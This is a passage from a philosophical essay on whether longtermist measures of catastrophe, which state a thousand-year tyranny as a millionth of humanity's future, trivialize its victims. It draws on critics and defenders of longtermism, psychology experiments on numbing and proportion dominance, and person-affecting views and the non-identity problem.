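Much of their complaint is that the newer definitions hide the values behind them. Bostrom openly ties humanity's potential to technological maturity, so a reader who dislikes that ideal can see it and reject it. Ord leaves "potential" open and proposes that, once the world is safe, humanity hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether the world is safe from dystopia without first deciding what a dystopia is. They think a definition that looks neutral can contain moral assumptions that even the researcher using it hasn't noticed.

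### Value, choice and attitude

The charge that the share-of-potential measure trivializes victims can mean at least three things. In the case of the person born in the regime's third century, critics may mean that the person's suffering matters little on this measure, which is a claim about value. They may mean that anyone who acts on the measure may neglect or even sacrifice this person to make the future slightly safer, which is a claim about choice. Or they may mean that people who get used to thinking in such shares will come to care less about the person, whatever their theory implies, which is a claim about attitude.

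One of these can occur without the others. A doctor after an earthquake may think two patients' pain equally terrible and still treat only the one she can save. Someone who thinks a harm is small on a cosmic scale may also believe that nobody may ever do certain things to a person. And people can grow cold after years of working with very large numbers without any change in their principles.

The critics do not all make the same claim. Cremer and Kemp's remark about future value is mostly about value, while Torres's example of a billion people facing electrocution is about choice. Schuster and Woods's charge of callousness is about attitude. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, also addresses attitude when it calls the emphasis on existential dangers "morally damaging" as well as theoretically unjustified. Singer's one sentence about the lens of existential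 risk combines at least two of the claims, since he worries both that the lens shrinks problems to almost nothing and that it provides a rationale for almost anything.

### Whether the suffering comes out as small

The simplest reply is that a comparison does not belittle the smaller thing. Greaves makes this reply in a footnote about animals. She has argued that human extinction would probably reduce expected value much more than the extinction of any other species, and she adds that this is only a comparison and is not meant to belittle species conservation. Likewise, on the billion-year estimate, a permanent tyranny would be a million times worse than one that lasted a thousand years, and both could still be enormous. However large the future is, the shorter one would take away 10^13 person-years of free life, or about a hundred billion lives. That is a hundred times the billion lives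 that Bostrom uses as his example of a huge ordinary good.

This reply works better for Greaves's footnote than for Bostrom's phrases. "Much larger than" is a comparison, whereas "mere", "small" and "scarcely register" sound like verdicts. Bostrom says in both the ripples passage and the massacre passage that he is taking the perspective of humanity as a whole. But humanity as a whole includes the people who died in the Second World War, so it is not a separate person who lived through the war and barely noticed it.

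Greaves also says that she is interested in the absolute loss of value and not in "the proportion of value lost in some grand cosmic sense". She is talking about life elsewhere in the universe. If all intelligent life on Earth died out while an unrelated alien civilisation carried on, she would still want the event to count as an existential catastrophe. Read alone, the remark looks more helpful to the critics, because it seems to reject the share-of-potential measure altogether. But her own definitions still refer to the loss of a "large fraction" of the value of humanity's future, and she counts humanity's distant descendants as part of that future.

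Greaves's reason for leaving out the aliens may extend further than she takes it. Suppose there are a million other civilisations, each with a future as good as humanity's. Human extinction would then destroy about a millionth of the value in the universe, the same share that the thousand-year tyranny takes up of a billion-year future. Greaves would say the aliens don't make the extinction any less bad, because their flourishing has nothing to do with it and does nothing for the people who die in it. But the free centuries after the tyranny also do nothing for the people who lived and died under it, so it is unclear why they should make the tyranny any less bad.

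Greaves could reply that the fraction in her definitions compares the absolute loss from the tyranny with the absolute loss from early extinction, without reducing either. This answers the charge about value, but a reader would still be wrong to infer "not very bad" from "not an existential catastrophe". Extinction also remains a million times worse than the tyranny in absolute terms.

Torres had accused longtermists of reinforcing racial injustice by favouring the rich over the extremely poor. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, replied that longtermists treat a person's date of birth as morally irrelevant, like race or nationality, and that they speak for future generations, who have no vote and no voice. In the running case, nearly all of the regime's victims are unborn when it takes power. A politician who thought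 only of the present public would ignore most of them, while a longtermist would count each of them in full. The victims' suffering looks small only when longtermists add everyone up, because it is compared with a million times as many person-years. A critic who accepts this has to object to the adding up, not to any discount on the victims.

### Neglect and sacrifice

The reply that comparing harms does not belittle them is much weaker against the claim about choice. Someone with a single budget who always funds the larger expected gain will give nothing to the smaller one, even if that gain is also large. Ranking harms does not settle which to fund, because cost and the chance of success matter too, so a lesser harm that people know how to prevent can still deserve the money. But Bostrom drew a practical lesson in 2013, writing that altruism is too scarce for us to "fritter it away on a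 plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Cremer and Kemp suspect that this description would cover work on global catastrophes that are not existential.

Belfield mainly argues that Torres chose the wrong target. He concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", and he thinks Bostrom's early writing was too eager to show that the argument works even on extreme assumptions. Newer versions of the argument, above all Ord's *The Precipice*, do not need extreme assumptions such as simulated minds or tiny probabilities. There could be trillions of future people even if humanity never left the Earth and lasted only as long as an average mammal species. Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks the right policies might reduce it by 1% to 10%.

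These changes make longtermism easier to believe, but they do little for the victims of a temporary tyranny. The share of one in a million already assumes that humanity stays on Earth. If humanity lasted another million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammal species, the tyranny would take up a tenth of one percent of that time, which is still small. The more realistic probabilities strengthen the case for putting the victims second. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save a hundredth of the future in expectation, as much as ten thousand such tyrannies would destroy on the billion-year estimate. When Bostrom made the comparison with a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, readers could suspect a mistake in the reasoning. Belfield's numbers remove that suspicion, but the future still takes priority over the victims.

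His more important point is that longtermists need not be total utilitarians. Ord finds support for their concerns in conservatism, obligations to the past and virtue ethics. A longtermist of this kind can refuse to treat people in certain ways, however much doing so would benefit the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that such traditions explain why many people should care about human extinction, but not why they should accept strong longtermism, and they think the non-utilitarian case for the strong view is weak so far. If they are right, the more room longtermists make for other values, as Belfield says they can, the harder it is to claim that the far future overrides everything else.

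Torres also argued that longtermists would have to commit mass murder if that would prevent extinction. Belfield answers that this is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. He adds that other ethical views can also permit terrible acts in extreme cases, and that it is odd to direct the accusation at people who put such a high priority on peace and disarmament. He is right that the problem is not unique to longtermism. But longtermists who are consequentialists still face it, and the number of lives they weigh against the victims is far larger than in the usual thought experiments.

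The debate over surveillance is closer to the question of AI-backed rule. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* explores whether humanity might need extremely intrusive surveillance and policing to stop people from misusing dangerous technology. Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system, and then an effort to protect humanity's potential would have helped to build the tyranny. Belfield also rejects the proposal, but because he thinks the main dangers come from states and large companies, so watching everyone would bring too little benefit to justify the drawbacks. That reason depends on who is actually dangerous, and for an imaginary world in which anyone with a microwave oven could make a nuclear weapon, he falls back on his general reply to objections against consequentialism.

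Cremer and Kemp find Ord more moderate than Bostrom about lesser catastrophes. Ord thinks it right to spend something on them because they can raise existential risk indirectly. That gives his readers a reason to oppose a temporary tyranny, if a world under a brutal regime is more likely to suffer an irreversible catastrophe. But this reason does not depend on the suffering of the regime's subjects, and the same reasoning would count in the regime's favour if it made extinction less likely. Ord can have other reasons for opposing tyranny, but they cannot come from the size of the future.

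### Caring less

The sentence Torres left out is the best evidence that Bostrom did not want his readers to care less about lesser catastrophes. In it, he separates the classification of disasters from the attitudes people should take to them, and suggests, with a "perhaps", taking the same attitude to both kinds of disaster. The population caption does not repeat this suggestion.

Belfield says most longtermists began with a commitment to ending extreme poverty or factory farming, and feel very conflicted about turning to other causes. If so, the theory has not made them indifferent. But they cared about distant suffering before they encountered the theory, so their example shows little about an official who learns the theory first, or a ruler looking for an excuse.

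Singer's worry is about followers of that kind, but rulers have used almost every ideal as an excuse for cruelty, including religion, national freedom and peace. The risk of abuse counts against an idea only if people are more likely to abuse it than the alternatives. The share-of-potential measure may be unusually easy to abuse, because a ruler who assumes a large enough future can make almost any present harm look negligible.

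Schuster and Woods raise a version of the worry that doesn't depend on a wicked ruler. They draw on the critic Alaimo, who argues that "scaling up" to the whole species hides poverty, drought and displacement and leaves the viewer feeling uninvolved. They add Theodor Adorno's complaint that "humanity" can become an empty word that covers up the difference between hunger and abundance. Both points are plausible readings of the caption, but neither shows that readers of Bostrom care less about the Holocaust than they did before. Testing that would take experiments, not close reading. If the wording does have that effect, writers could try the easy remedy of printing the figure of a hundred billion lives next to the millionth.

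## Whether stating harm as a share makes people care less

Critics may mean three things by trivializing, and the claim about attitude is the easiest to test. An experimenter could describe the thousand-year regime to some people as a millionth of humanity's future and to others as a hundred billion lives, and ask both groups how bad it was. The closest experiments psychologists have run are simpler and test whether saving the same number of people seems less worthwhile when they belong to a larger group.

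### Refugee camps of different sizes

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials of a small developing country choosing between aid programmes that cost about the same. Two of the programmes would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a transport programme and an employment programme, but not with each other, on a scale from -6 to +6 on which positive numbers favoured the refugees. The small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme -0.20, although nearly all the students understood that both would save the same number of people. When the researchers then asked directly which camp it was better to save lives in, 44% chose the smaller, 14% chose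 the larger, and 42% had no preference.

There could be good practical reasons for choosing the smaller camp. Water might cause a riot if there is far too little to go round, and cured patients might catch the disease again in a more crowded place. But only one student mentioned riots, and several of the seven who mentioned infection used it as an argument for helping the larger camp.

The effect was stronger in a second experiment with 162 students, in which a plane carrying purification equipment could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. Sending it to a small camp would meet another 45% of the need for clean water, while sending it to a large camp would meet another 2%. The students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They would have sent the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. (These figures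 leave out the 17% of students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in the small camps.)

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with how people perceive light and sound. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and hardly any in a bright one.

These results give the critics some support, since they show that a large denominator can make a fixed number of lives seem less important. But the students were rating help rather than suffering, and someone can find the larger camp's situation more terrible and still feel that 4,500 rescues do less to solve it. The denominators also differ. The refugees left without help in the large camp needed water too, whereas nearly all the people in the denominator of the millionth would live after the regime had fallen and would not need rescuing from it.

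### Showing both numbers

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found some evidence that people rely less on proportions when they can also see the totals. They asked 165 students to act as chair of a medical charity and say how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. One disease killed 15,000 people a year, another 160,000 and a third 290,000. About 65% of the students demanded more lives for the deadlier diseases. Their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000, which values a life at about $1,100 in the first case and $100 in the last. Another 28% gave the same number for all three diseases, and their median answer was 100 lives.

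The same students then saw all three treatments together, with the number of lives each would save. The treatment that saved the most lives (20,000) saved 7% of those at risk, and the one that saved the fewest (10,000) saved two-thirds. More than 60% of the students now ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16% by the proportion.

In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) found the tendency harder to remove. He gave 44 students a series of dilemmas, such as an anthrax attack on two cities with too little antibiotic for both. One programme would save 225 of 300 people at risk in one city, and another would save 230 of 920 in the other. When students saw only one programme, they gave more support to the kind that saved a larger proportion (0.88 against 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1), as Fetherstonhaugh's group and others had found. When they saw both, 48% of their responses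 still favoured the programme that saved fewer people. The small difference in lives saved may have contributed, since saving three-quarters of a group instead of a quarter meant saving only five fewer people.

Bartels also ran a study on whether people would defend such choices. Of 70 students, 49 rated the difference in the number saved as more important than the difference in the proportion saved. Those who had leaned most towards proportions tended to admit that the numbers should have influenced them more, or the proportions less. Many of the students therefore regarded their own preference for proportions as a mistake.

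Bartels found the same habit of thinking in proportions when 168 students considered discounts, lawsuits and homework, so it doesn't seem to be a special coldness towards victims. When asked how much time they would have to save on one term paper to match a given saving on another, about two-thirds matched the percentage saved rather than the number of hours.

People who are used to working with numbers may be less swayed by proportions. Bartels found that students who enjoyed analytical thinking relied less on proportions when they compared two programmes side by side. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* reports a similar link with several tests of deliberation and numeracy, but only where choosing the higher proportion would mean saving fewer lives. Neither result shows that trained analysts are immune, and when Bartels's students saw one programme at a time, the analytical ones were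 swayed as much as the rest. An expert who reads only that a tyranny would destroy a millionth of the future similarly has nothing to compare it with.

The mistake Bartels studied also depends on comparing shares of groups of different sizes. A war that kills a tenth of a country of ten million people may sound worse than a tyranny that takes up a millionth of the future, though the war kills one million people and the tyranny takes up a hundred billion lives. Comparing the thousand-year tyranny with extinction avoids this problem, because both losses are shares of the same future and so rank in the same order as their totals.

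Large totals can also numb people. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an earlier study by Summers, Slovic and others in which people's sense of the size of a war grew much more slowly than its death toll. Perceived size best fit the death toll raised to the power 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths would seem only about twice as big. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews evidence that compassion sometimes even falls as the number of victims rises. Slovic (2024) restates the general finding in *Valuing life*, writing that a life loses its value when it is one of many endangered by a larger tragedy, though he co-authored the refugee studies and so is not an independent judge of them.

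If so, "a hundred billion lives" may not move readers much more than "a millionth". When Summers and colleagues gave the number of deaths per day instead of per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, so people's judgments grew almost in proportion to the toll. Put that way, the thousand-year tyranny takes up about 274,000 whole lives a day.

These experiments cannot show whether the share-of-potential measure is correct. A risk of one in a hundred thousand sounds smaller than 80,000 deaths in a world of eight billion people, but it is the same risk. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues think the value of saving people should not depend on how many others remain unsaved. This moral premise is plausible, but their experiments test only whether people follow it.

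### How much worse extinction seems

Parfit's thought experiment is another way to find out what people attend to. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. (Parfit's version had 99% dead, but the researchers used 80% to make recovery seem plausible.) Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Choosing the second means judging extinction uniquely bad.

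The researchers tried several versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded people that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

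| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the Oxford one 196. The last column comes from 71 people recruited through groups concerned with existential risk and a newsletter for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. All 71 named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

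Most ordinary people do not judge a catastrophe by the share of the future it destroys unless someone draws their attention to the future. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people feel strongly for the victims. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken that feeling, and in Britain both roughly doubled the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad. In the American sample, the sterility version's effect was not quite statistically significant.

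The reminder of the long-term future, only a few sentences long, roughly doubled the percentage of people who thought the loss of the last 20% of humanity mattered more than the loss of the first 80%. This doesn't show that concern for the future competes with concern for victims, because the researchers asked only which difference was greater. Someone who read the reminder could think the deaths of 80% of humanity exactly as terrible as before, and extinction worse than before. To find out whether the reminder made people care less, the researchers would have needed to ask how bad the 80% catastrophe was on its own, or how much people would give to help its survivors.

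People focused on existential risk answered very differently from everyone else, but that doesn't settle the matter either. They may have joined these groups because they already thought that way.

Schubert and colleagues doubt that the unprompted answers reflect people's considered views, because many had not thought about the long term at all. They found that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection (the habit of checking one's first answer) were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This makes it harder to use the research on numbing against longtermism, because reflection seems to lead people away from proportions and towards totals, and totals that include future people favour the longtermist's conclusion. But the association was modest, and a reflective person can still have reasons not to count people who do not yet exist.

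The quality of the future made a large difference, which suggests that people would care less about survival if the survivors faced permanent tyranny. The main experiments did not test that scenario, or one in which a tyranny arises and later falls.

### What happens when people learn to reason this way

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports studies that come closer to testing how longtermist reasoning affects people's other concerns. In surveys in the United States and China, between 66% and 70% of each sample thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Yet when 251 Americans ranked eight social issues by importance, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

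The researchers then tried to change these priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be before reducing it became society's highest priority. All the participants then answered the same question about extinction. The median answer was 9.5% among those who had considered the city first and 20% among the rest. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and addressing problems such as healthcare and education.

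In another experiment, with 568 people, some spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to calculate expected value and then had to apply it to extinction. This lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5% but didn't change their priorities. If the lesson had made them indifferent to the sick and the poor, one would expect them to have moved money away from healthcare, but they didn't.

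That is mildly reassuring, but 15 minutes of training is a poor model of a career spent comparing astronomical numbers, and Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed. The participants also chose between extinction and ordinary social problems, so the study doesn't show whether the lesson would have changed how they saw a tyranny that ends.

### Death tolls scaled to world population

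Historians have also argued over measuring atrocities as a share of population. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries, and he ranked history's worst atrocities by scaling their death tolls to the world population of the mid-twentieth century. The Second World War, with 55 million deaths, came ninth. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China came first, with an estimated 36 million deaths that scaled to 429 million.

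One objection is that the Chinese figure comes from a steep fall in the number of people on census registers, and much of that fall probably happened because officials could no longer count people during a civil war. Matthew White, who compiled the atrocity statistics Pinker used, gave a toll of 13 million in his own book. But scaled the same way, that would still be about 155 million, nearly three times the toll of the Second World War, so better data would not remove the effect of the scaling.

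Another objection is that a person murdered in 1942 lost no less because more people were alive then than in the eighth century. Pinker accepts that a victim suffers just as much however many other people are alive. He uses proportions to estimate how likely a person in a given age was to die by violence. The population at the time is a sensible denominator for that purpose, but the resulting ranking does not show which event did the most harm. It also compares slave trades that lasted centuries with a war that lasted six years, although a longer event can take victims from more generations.

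The same division gives a risk of 100% for the thousand-year tyranny. Pinker asks about the risk to people living at the time, and everyone alive in those thousand years lives under the regime. The share becomes a millionth only when the denominator also includes people who live after the regime has fallen, and they run no risk from it.

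## Person-affecting views and the people born under the regime

The calculation that a thousand-year tyranny is a millionth of the future counts every year humanity might live through, and so includes people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Many philosophers doubt that failing to create those people is a loss to anybody. They hold person-affecting views, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Melinda Roberts's *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Parfit's statement of the idea, "what is bad must be bad for someone". Jan Narveson wrote that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

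Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues against these views but explains their appeal. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, and nobody else is affected, no existing person is worse off, so the decision seems to have no victim. Person-affecting views disagree about choices that determine who will exist. Thornley imagines a choice between creating Amy, with a barely good life (a welfare level of 1), and creating Bobby, with a wonderful one (100). On a narrow person-affecting view, either choice is permissible, because if Amy is created, she cannot complain and Bobby will never exist. On a wide view, one must create Bobby.

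Many people also accept what the philosopher Jeff McMahan named the asymmetry. On this view, it is wrong to create a child whose life would be worse than no life at all, but it is not wrong to choose not to have a child who would be happy, because that happiness is not a reason to create the child.

### A smaller denominator

Ten billion people are alive when the regime takes power. If everyone lives to eighty and the population is stable, they have an average of forty years left, or 4 × 10^11 person-years in total. Painless extinction would take away all of those years. The calculation that gives one millionth assumes that the regime removes all the value from life, so for these people the tyranny is as bad as extinction, and its share of what extinction would destroy is 100%.

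The size of humanity's future no longer matters, since it makes no difference to the ten billion people alive at the takeover whether their distant descendants would have settled other galaxies. The length of the regime hardly matters either. After eighty years they are all dead, so a regime that falls in its eighty-first year is as bad for them as one that lasts forever.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put the person-affecting position on extinction more strongly in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, writing that in the spirit of such views extinction is "in itself at worst neutral". That can be right only if we set aside the years the last generation loses. Each person may also lose many more than forty years. The blog post *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) raises the possibility that advanced technology could let existing people live very long lives, or think faster and so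 fit more life into each calendar year. If a free society would have given each of the ten billion another thousand years, the takeover would deprive them of 10^13 person-years, as many as the regime rules over in total.

Counting future people, but for less than people alive now, seems an attractive compromise. Chappell (2024), in *QB*, an extract from a book on doing good, thinks the most plausible view lies somewhere between counting them equally and, in a wide range of cases, not counting them at all. But the future is so large that a middle position is hard to hold. Suppose a year of life for someone not yet born counts 1% as much as a year for someone alive at the takeover. On the billion-year estimate, the tyranny is then about five millionths as bad as extinction, hardly more than before. For it to be even a quarter as bad, the weight would have to be about one in eight million, which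 is very close to not counting future people at all.

### People born after the takeover

With 125 million births a year, about 125 billion people are born during the regime's thousand years. They account for about 96% of the 10^13 person-years lived under it, and the people alive at the takeover account for the other 4%.

Narrow views have trouble with these 125 billion because of how people come to exist. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, and a delay of a few seconds at conception would very probably have produced somebody else. Southan's *Summary*, an account of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, points out that crossing a street and making a stranger pause can change who is born in the near future. Greaves imagines someone who helps a person across the road and, through effects of this kind, brings about a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. A world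 takeover would change where billions of people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so apart from the roughly ninety million babies already in the womb, hardly anyone born under the regime would have existed without it.

The person born in the regime's third century therefore owes their existence to the takeover. Unless their life is worse than never existing, the takeover did not make them worse off, and on a narrow view they have no complaint against it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parfit's best-known example is a community that uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. The people in the depleted world would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources, so it is hard to find anyone the policy made worse off. A critic who adopted a narrow view to defend the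 tyranny's victims would leave out more than nine-tenths of them.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of the slave child is closer to life under a regime. A couple sign a $50,000 contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man who will keep it as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. Without the contract, the couple would have conceived at a different moment and had a different child. Nearly everyone thinks the couple have done something terrible, yet they seem to have made nobody worse off.

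A narrow view does not excuse what the regime does to people once they exist. If the police imprison the person born in the third century, they make that person worse off than if they had left them alone. In any year when the rulers could step down and refuse to, they make the ten billion people then alive worse off. But people deciding at the outset whether to resist the takeover are choosing between two futures with different populations. On a narrow view, they need only weigh the interests of fewer than one in thirteen of the regime's victims, unless some of the others will have lives worse than nothing.

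Debates about reparations for slavery raise the same difficulty. Enslaved people were plainly victims, but their descendants would probably not exist if slavery had never happened. If compensation is owed only to people whom the wrong made worse off, the descendants seem to have no claim. The philosopher Andrew Cohen asks how anyone could have a claim to compensation for "a wrong that was a condition of her existence". Many theorists resist this conclusion. The regime's later subjects are in a stronger position than descendants born after abolition, because they can complain that the regime is still oppressing them. People born after its fall to families it had ruined would be in much the same position as the descendants of slaves.

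Some philosophers accept the narrow view's conclusion. David Heyd thinks that comparing a life with never existing makes no sense, so even creating a wretched life cannot make anyone worse off. David Boonin accepts the conclusion only for lives that are not worse than nothing. He thinks people resist it because a low quality of life nearly always means that someone has made a person worse off, and they forget the exceptions. Roberts answers that philosophers since Parfit have clearly distinguished a low quality of life from being made worse off, and still think it wrong to use up the resources.

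Thornley's further objection to narrow views adds a third option to the choice between Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100, which is to create both at 10. If it is permissible to create Amy at 1, one may leave her worse off than she could have been just to avoid creating another person with a good life. If it is permissible to create both, one may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life. If one may create only Bobby at 100, adding an option that it would be wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy at 1, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this last result to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie, then switched to blueberry when he learned that the restaurant also had cherry.

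### Wide views

Wide views take much better account of the people born under the regime. Greaves and MacAskill explain that a wide view typically matches the people in one outcome with people in the other and compares their well-being pair by pair, whether or not they are the same people. The person born in the regime's third century then has a counterpart in the free world who was born at about the same time and lived a much better life. The difference between them counts as a loss, and the total over all the pairs again includes all 10^13 person-years.

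The table gives the loss on each kind of view relative to a free future of a billion years on Earth, assuming that life under the regime has no value. The wide view in the table does not count failing to create people as a loss.

| View | Painless extinction | Thousand-year tyranny | Permanent tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts, including the never-born | 10^19 | 10^13 | 10^19 |
| Narrow | 4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^11 |
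| Wide | 4 × 10^11 | 10^13 | 10^19 |

On the wide view, the thousand-year tyranny is 25 times as bad as extinction but still only a millionth as bad as a permanent tyranny. Extinction leaves nobody to match with the people of the free world, while a permanent tyranny has as many people as the free world does. So leaving out people who are never born changes the comparison with extinction, but it doesn't make a temporary tyranny any worse relative to a permanent one.

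If life under the regime were half as good as free life, these totals would also imply a loss of 5 × 10^12 person-years' worth of value from the tyranny and only 4 × 10^11 from extinction. Ranking the two by these losses would make the tyranny more than twelve times worse. That is odd, because everyone alive at the takeover would be better off living under the regime than dying, and the people born later would have lives worth living. A defender of the wide view can refuse to rank outcomes this way, but must then stop judging catastrophes by how much is lost compared with a free future.

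Parfit (2017) avoids the oddity by holding that causing someone to have a life worth living benefits that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. One outcome can then be better because it benefits people more in total, or because it benefits each person more. But if existence is a benefit, extinction withholds it from everyone who would have lived, and counting total benefit puts the 10^19 person-years back in the denominator. Roberts complains that mixed theories of this kind do not yet specify how to balance their values, so nobody can test what they imply.

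Thornley's objection to wide views concerns choices made in sequence. Suppose pulling one lever creates Amy with wellbeing 1, and pulling a second lever later prevents the existence of Bobby, who would have had wellbeing 100. On a person-affecting view, each choice is permissible by itself. But if someone ties the levers together, so that the only options are to pull both or neither, a wide view makes pulling both wrong, although the results are the same. A wide view could forbid the sequence too, but then whether someone may decline to have a happy child would depend on which children they had decades ago.

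A takeover resembles the tied levers, since a single act both prevents the free population and brings the oppressed one into existence. But a ruler could do these separately, letting the population dwindle almost to nothing through free choices and then, a century later, creating billions of people to live under his rule. On a wide view that permits this sequence, he might escape a complaint he would have faced for doing both at once, although the people living under him would be just as badly off.

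### When lives are worse than nothing

The asymmetry brings the people born later back into the calculation without matching them to counterparts, but only if their lives are bad enough. If, as before, a year under the regime is as bad as k free years are good, the people alive at the takeover lose 1 + k free years for each remaining year of their lives. The people born later suffer k years' worth of harm for each year they live under the regime. Together, these harms make the tyranny 1 + 25k times as bad as extinction, or 26 times as bad if k is 1. When the never-born counted, k had to be about 500,000 for the tyranny to be half as bad as extinction.

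The averages could hide many complaints, because the asymmetry applies to each person separately. If the regime gave one in twenty of the people born after the takeover a life worse than nothing, more than six billion people would have a complaint, however pleasant the other lives were. The others would have none, even if they spent their whole lives under surveillance, with no say in how they were governed, and their lives were only slightly better than nothing. Many people have found things worth living for under dictatorships, so the asymmetry alone would probably leave out most of the regime's victims.

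The asymmetry also has an awkward implication for the free future. On the billion-year estimate, about 10^17 people would be born on Earth. If one in a thousand of them had a life worse than nothing, the free future would contain a thousand times as many miserable people as were born under the regime. If happy lives do not count in favour of creating people, preventing all these miserable lives looks like a reason to welcome extinction. Mogensen has argued elsewhere that the asymmetry does not lead to this conclusion. Roberts addresses a different worry, that it is inconsistent to count a miserable person's existence as bad and a happy person's non-existence as neutral. She replies that one can hold that a loss matters only if the person exists in the future where it occurs, which is true of the miserable person's loss but not the happy person's.

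Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes a version that would include more victims. He holds that the suffering within a life gives people a reason that can require them not to create it, even if the life is worth living overall. Happiness gives only a permitting reason, which can make creating someone acceptable but never obligatory. On his view, the suffering of the person born in the third century counts against the takeover even if they are glad to be alive. The view captures less of the harm to people whom a regime keeps comfortable and ignorant, since they have lost a great deal but may hardly suffer.

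### Wronged without being made worse off

Perhaps the takeover can wrong people born later without making them worse off. James Woodward (1986) defends such a view with the example of a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but the agent has still violated his right not to face racial discrimination. By the same reasoning, everyone has a right not to be born a slave, and the couple in Kavka's case violate this right even though their child would not otherwise have existed. People born under the regime could say that the takeover violated their rights to liberty and a say in government.

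Parfit objects that someone who is glad to be alive may not regret the choice that violated their right, and that perhaps we should treat the right as waived. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient does nothing wrong. The objection seems weaker as a defense of a regime than of parents, because the regime's subjects can value their lives and still object to every year of oppression. David Velleman, another defender of rights of this kind, argues that a child who is glad to be born has not given up a claim to a decent start in life.

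A more serious difficulty is that the view may condemn the wrong people. If being born into slavery violates a child's right, an enslaved couple who have a child seem to violate it, and so would every other parent under the regime. One reply is that the wrong lies in unfair exploitation. The couple who sell their child exploit it and the enslaved couple do not, so the blame would fall on the rulers and not on their subjects. Even so, showing that the takeover violated someone's right doesn't show how bad the takeover was, so the share-of-potential measure still lacks an amount of badness to divide.

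Other philosophers reject the assumption that harming people means making them worse off. Seana Shiffrin imagines someone who drops a gold bar as a gift and injures the recipient. The gift makes the recipient better off overall, but the injury is still a harm. Elizabeth Harman counts causing pain, disease, disability or death as harm, whether or not the person would otherwise have been better off. On such accounts the regime's cruelties could count as harms that the takeover caused. But defenders have to decide which conditions count as harms, and explain how a surgeon who opens a patient's chest to save his life differs in kind from an attacker who cuts it open for no reason.

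On T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if any principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Rahul Kumar applies this to future people by asking what a person in a certain position could reject, whoever that person turns out to be. An employer owes certain things to whoever fills a job. Similarly, one might owe it to whoever is living three centuries from now not to impose a tyranny on them, and those people could say that the takeover had wronged them. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues more simply that people who will exist have the same standing as people alive now, while merely possible people have none. Roberts thinks this view faces the usual difficulties of giving special status to people who will exist, since whether they exist depends on the choice itself.

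Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, is sympathetic to Kumar's idea but argues that it does not fit Scanlon's theory. If the complaint belongs to a type of person, people owe their duties to types and not to one another. If it belongs to the individual but concerns how the type fares, the individual does not really have it on their own behalf. Martin imagines a choice between an expensive treatment for a painful disease and a cheaper, less effective one, each suitable for different patients. The type "a future patient" would do better with the expensive treatment. But someone who can have only the cheaper one wants the health service to offer it, and it would be strange to say that doing so wronged her because other patients would have fared better with the expensive one.

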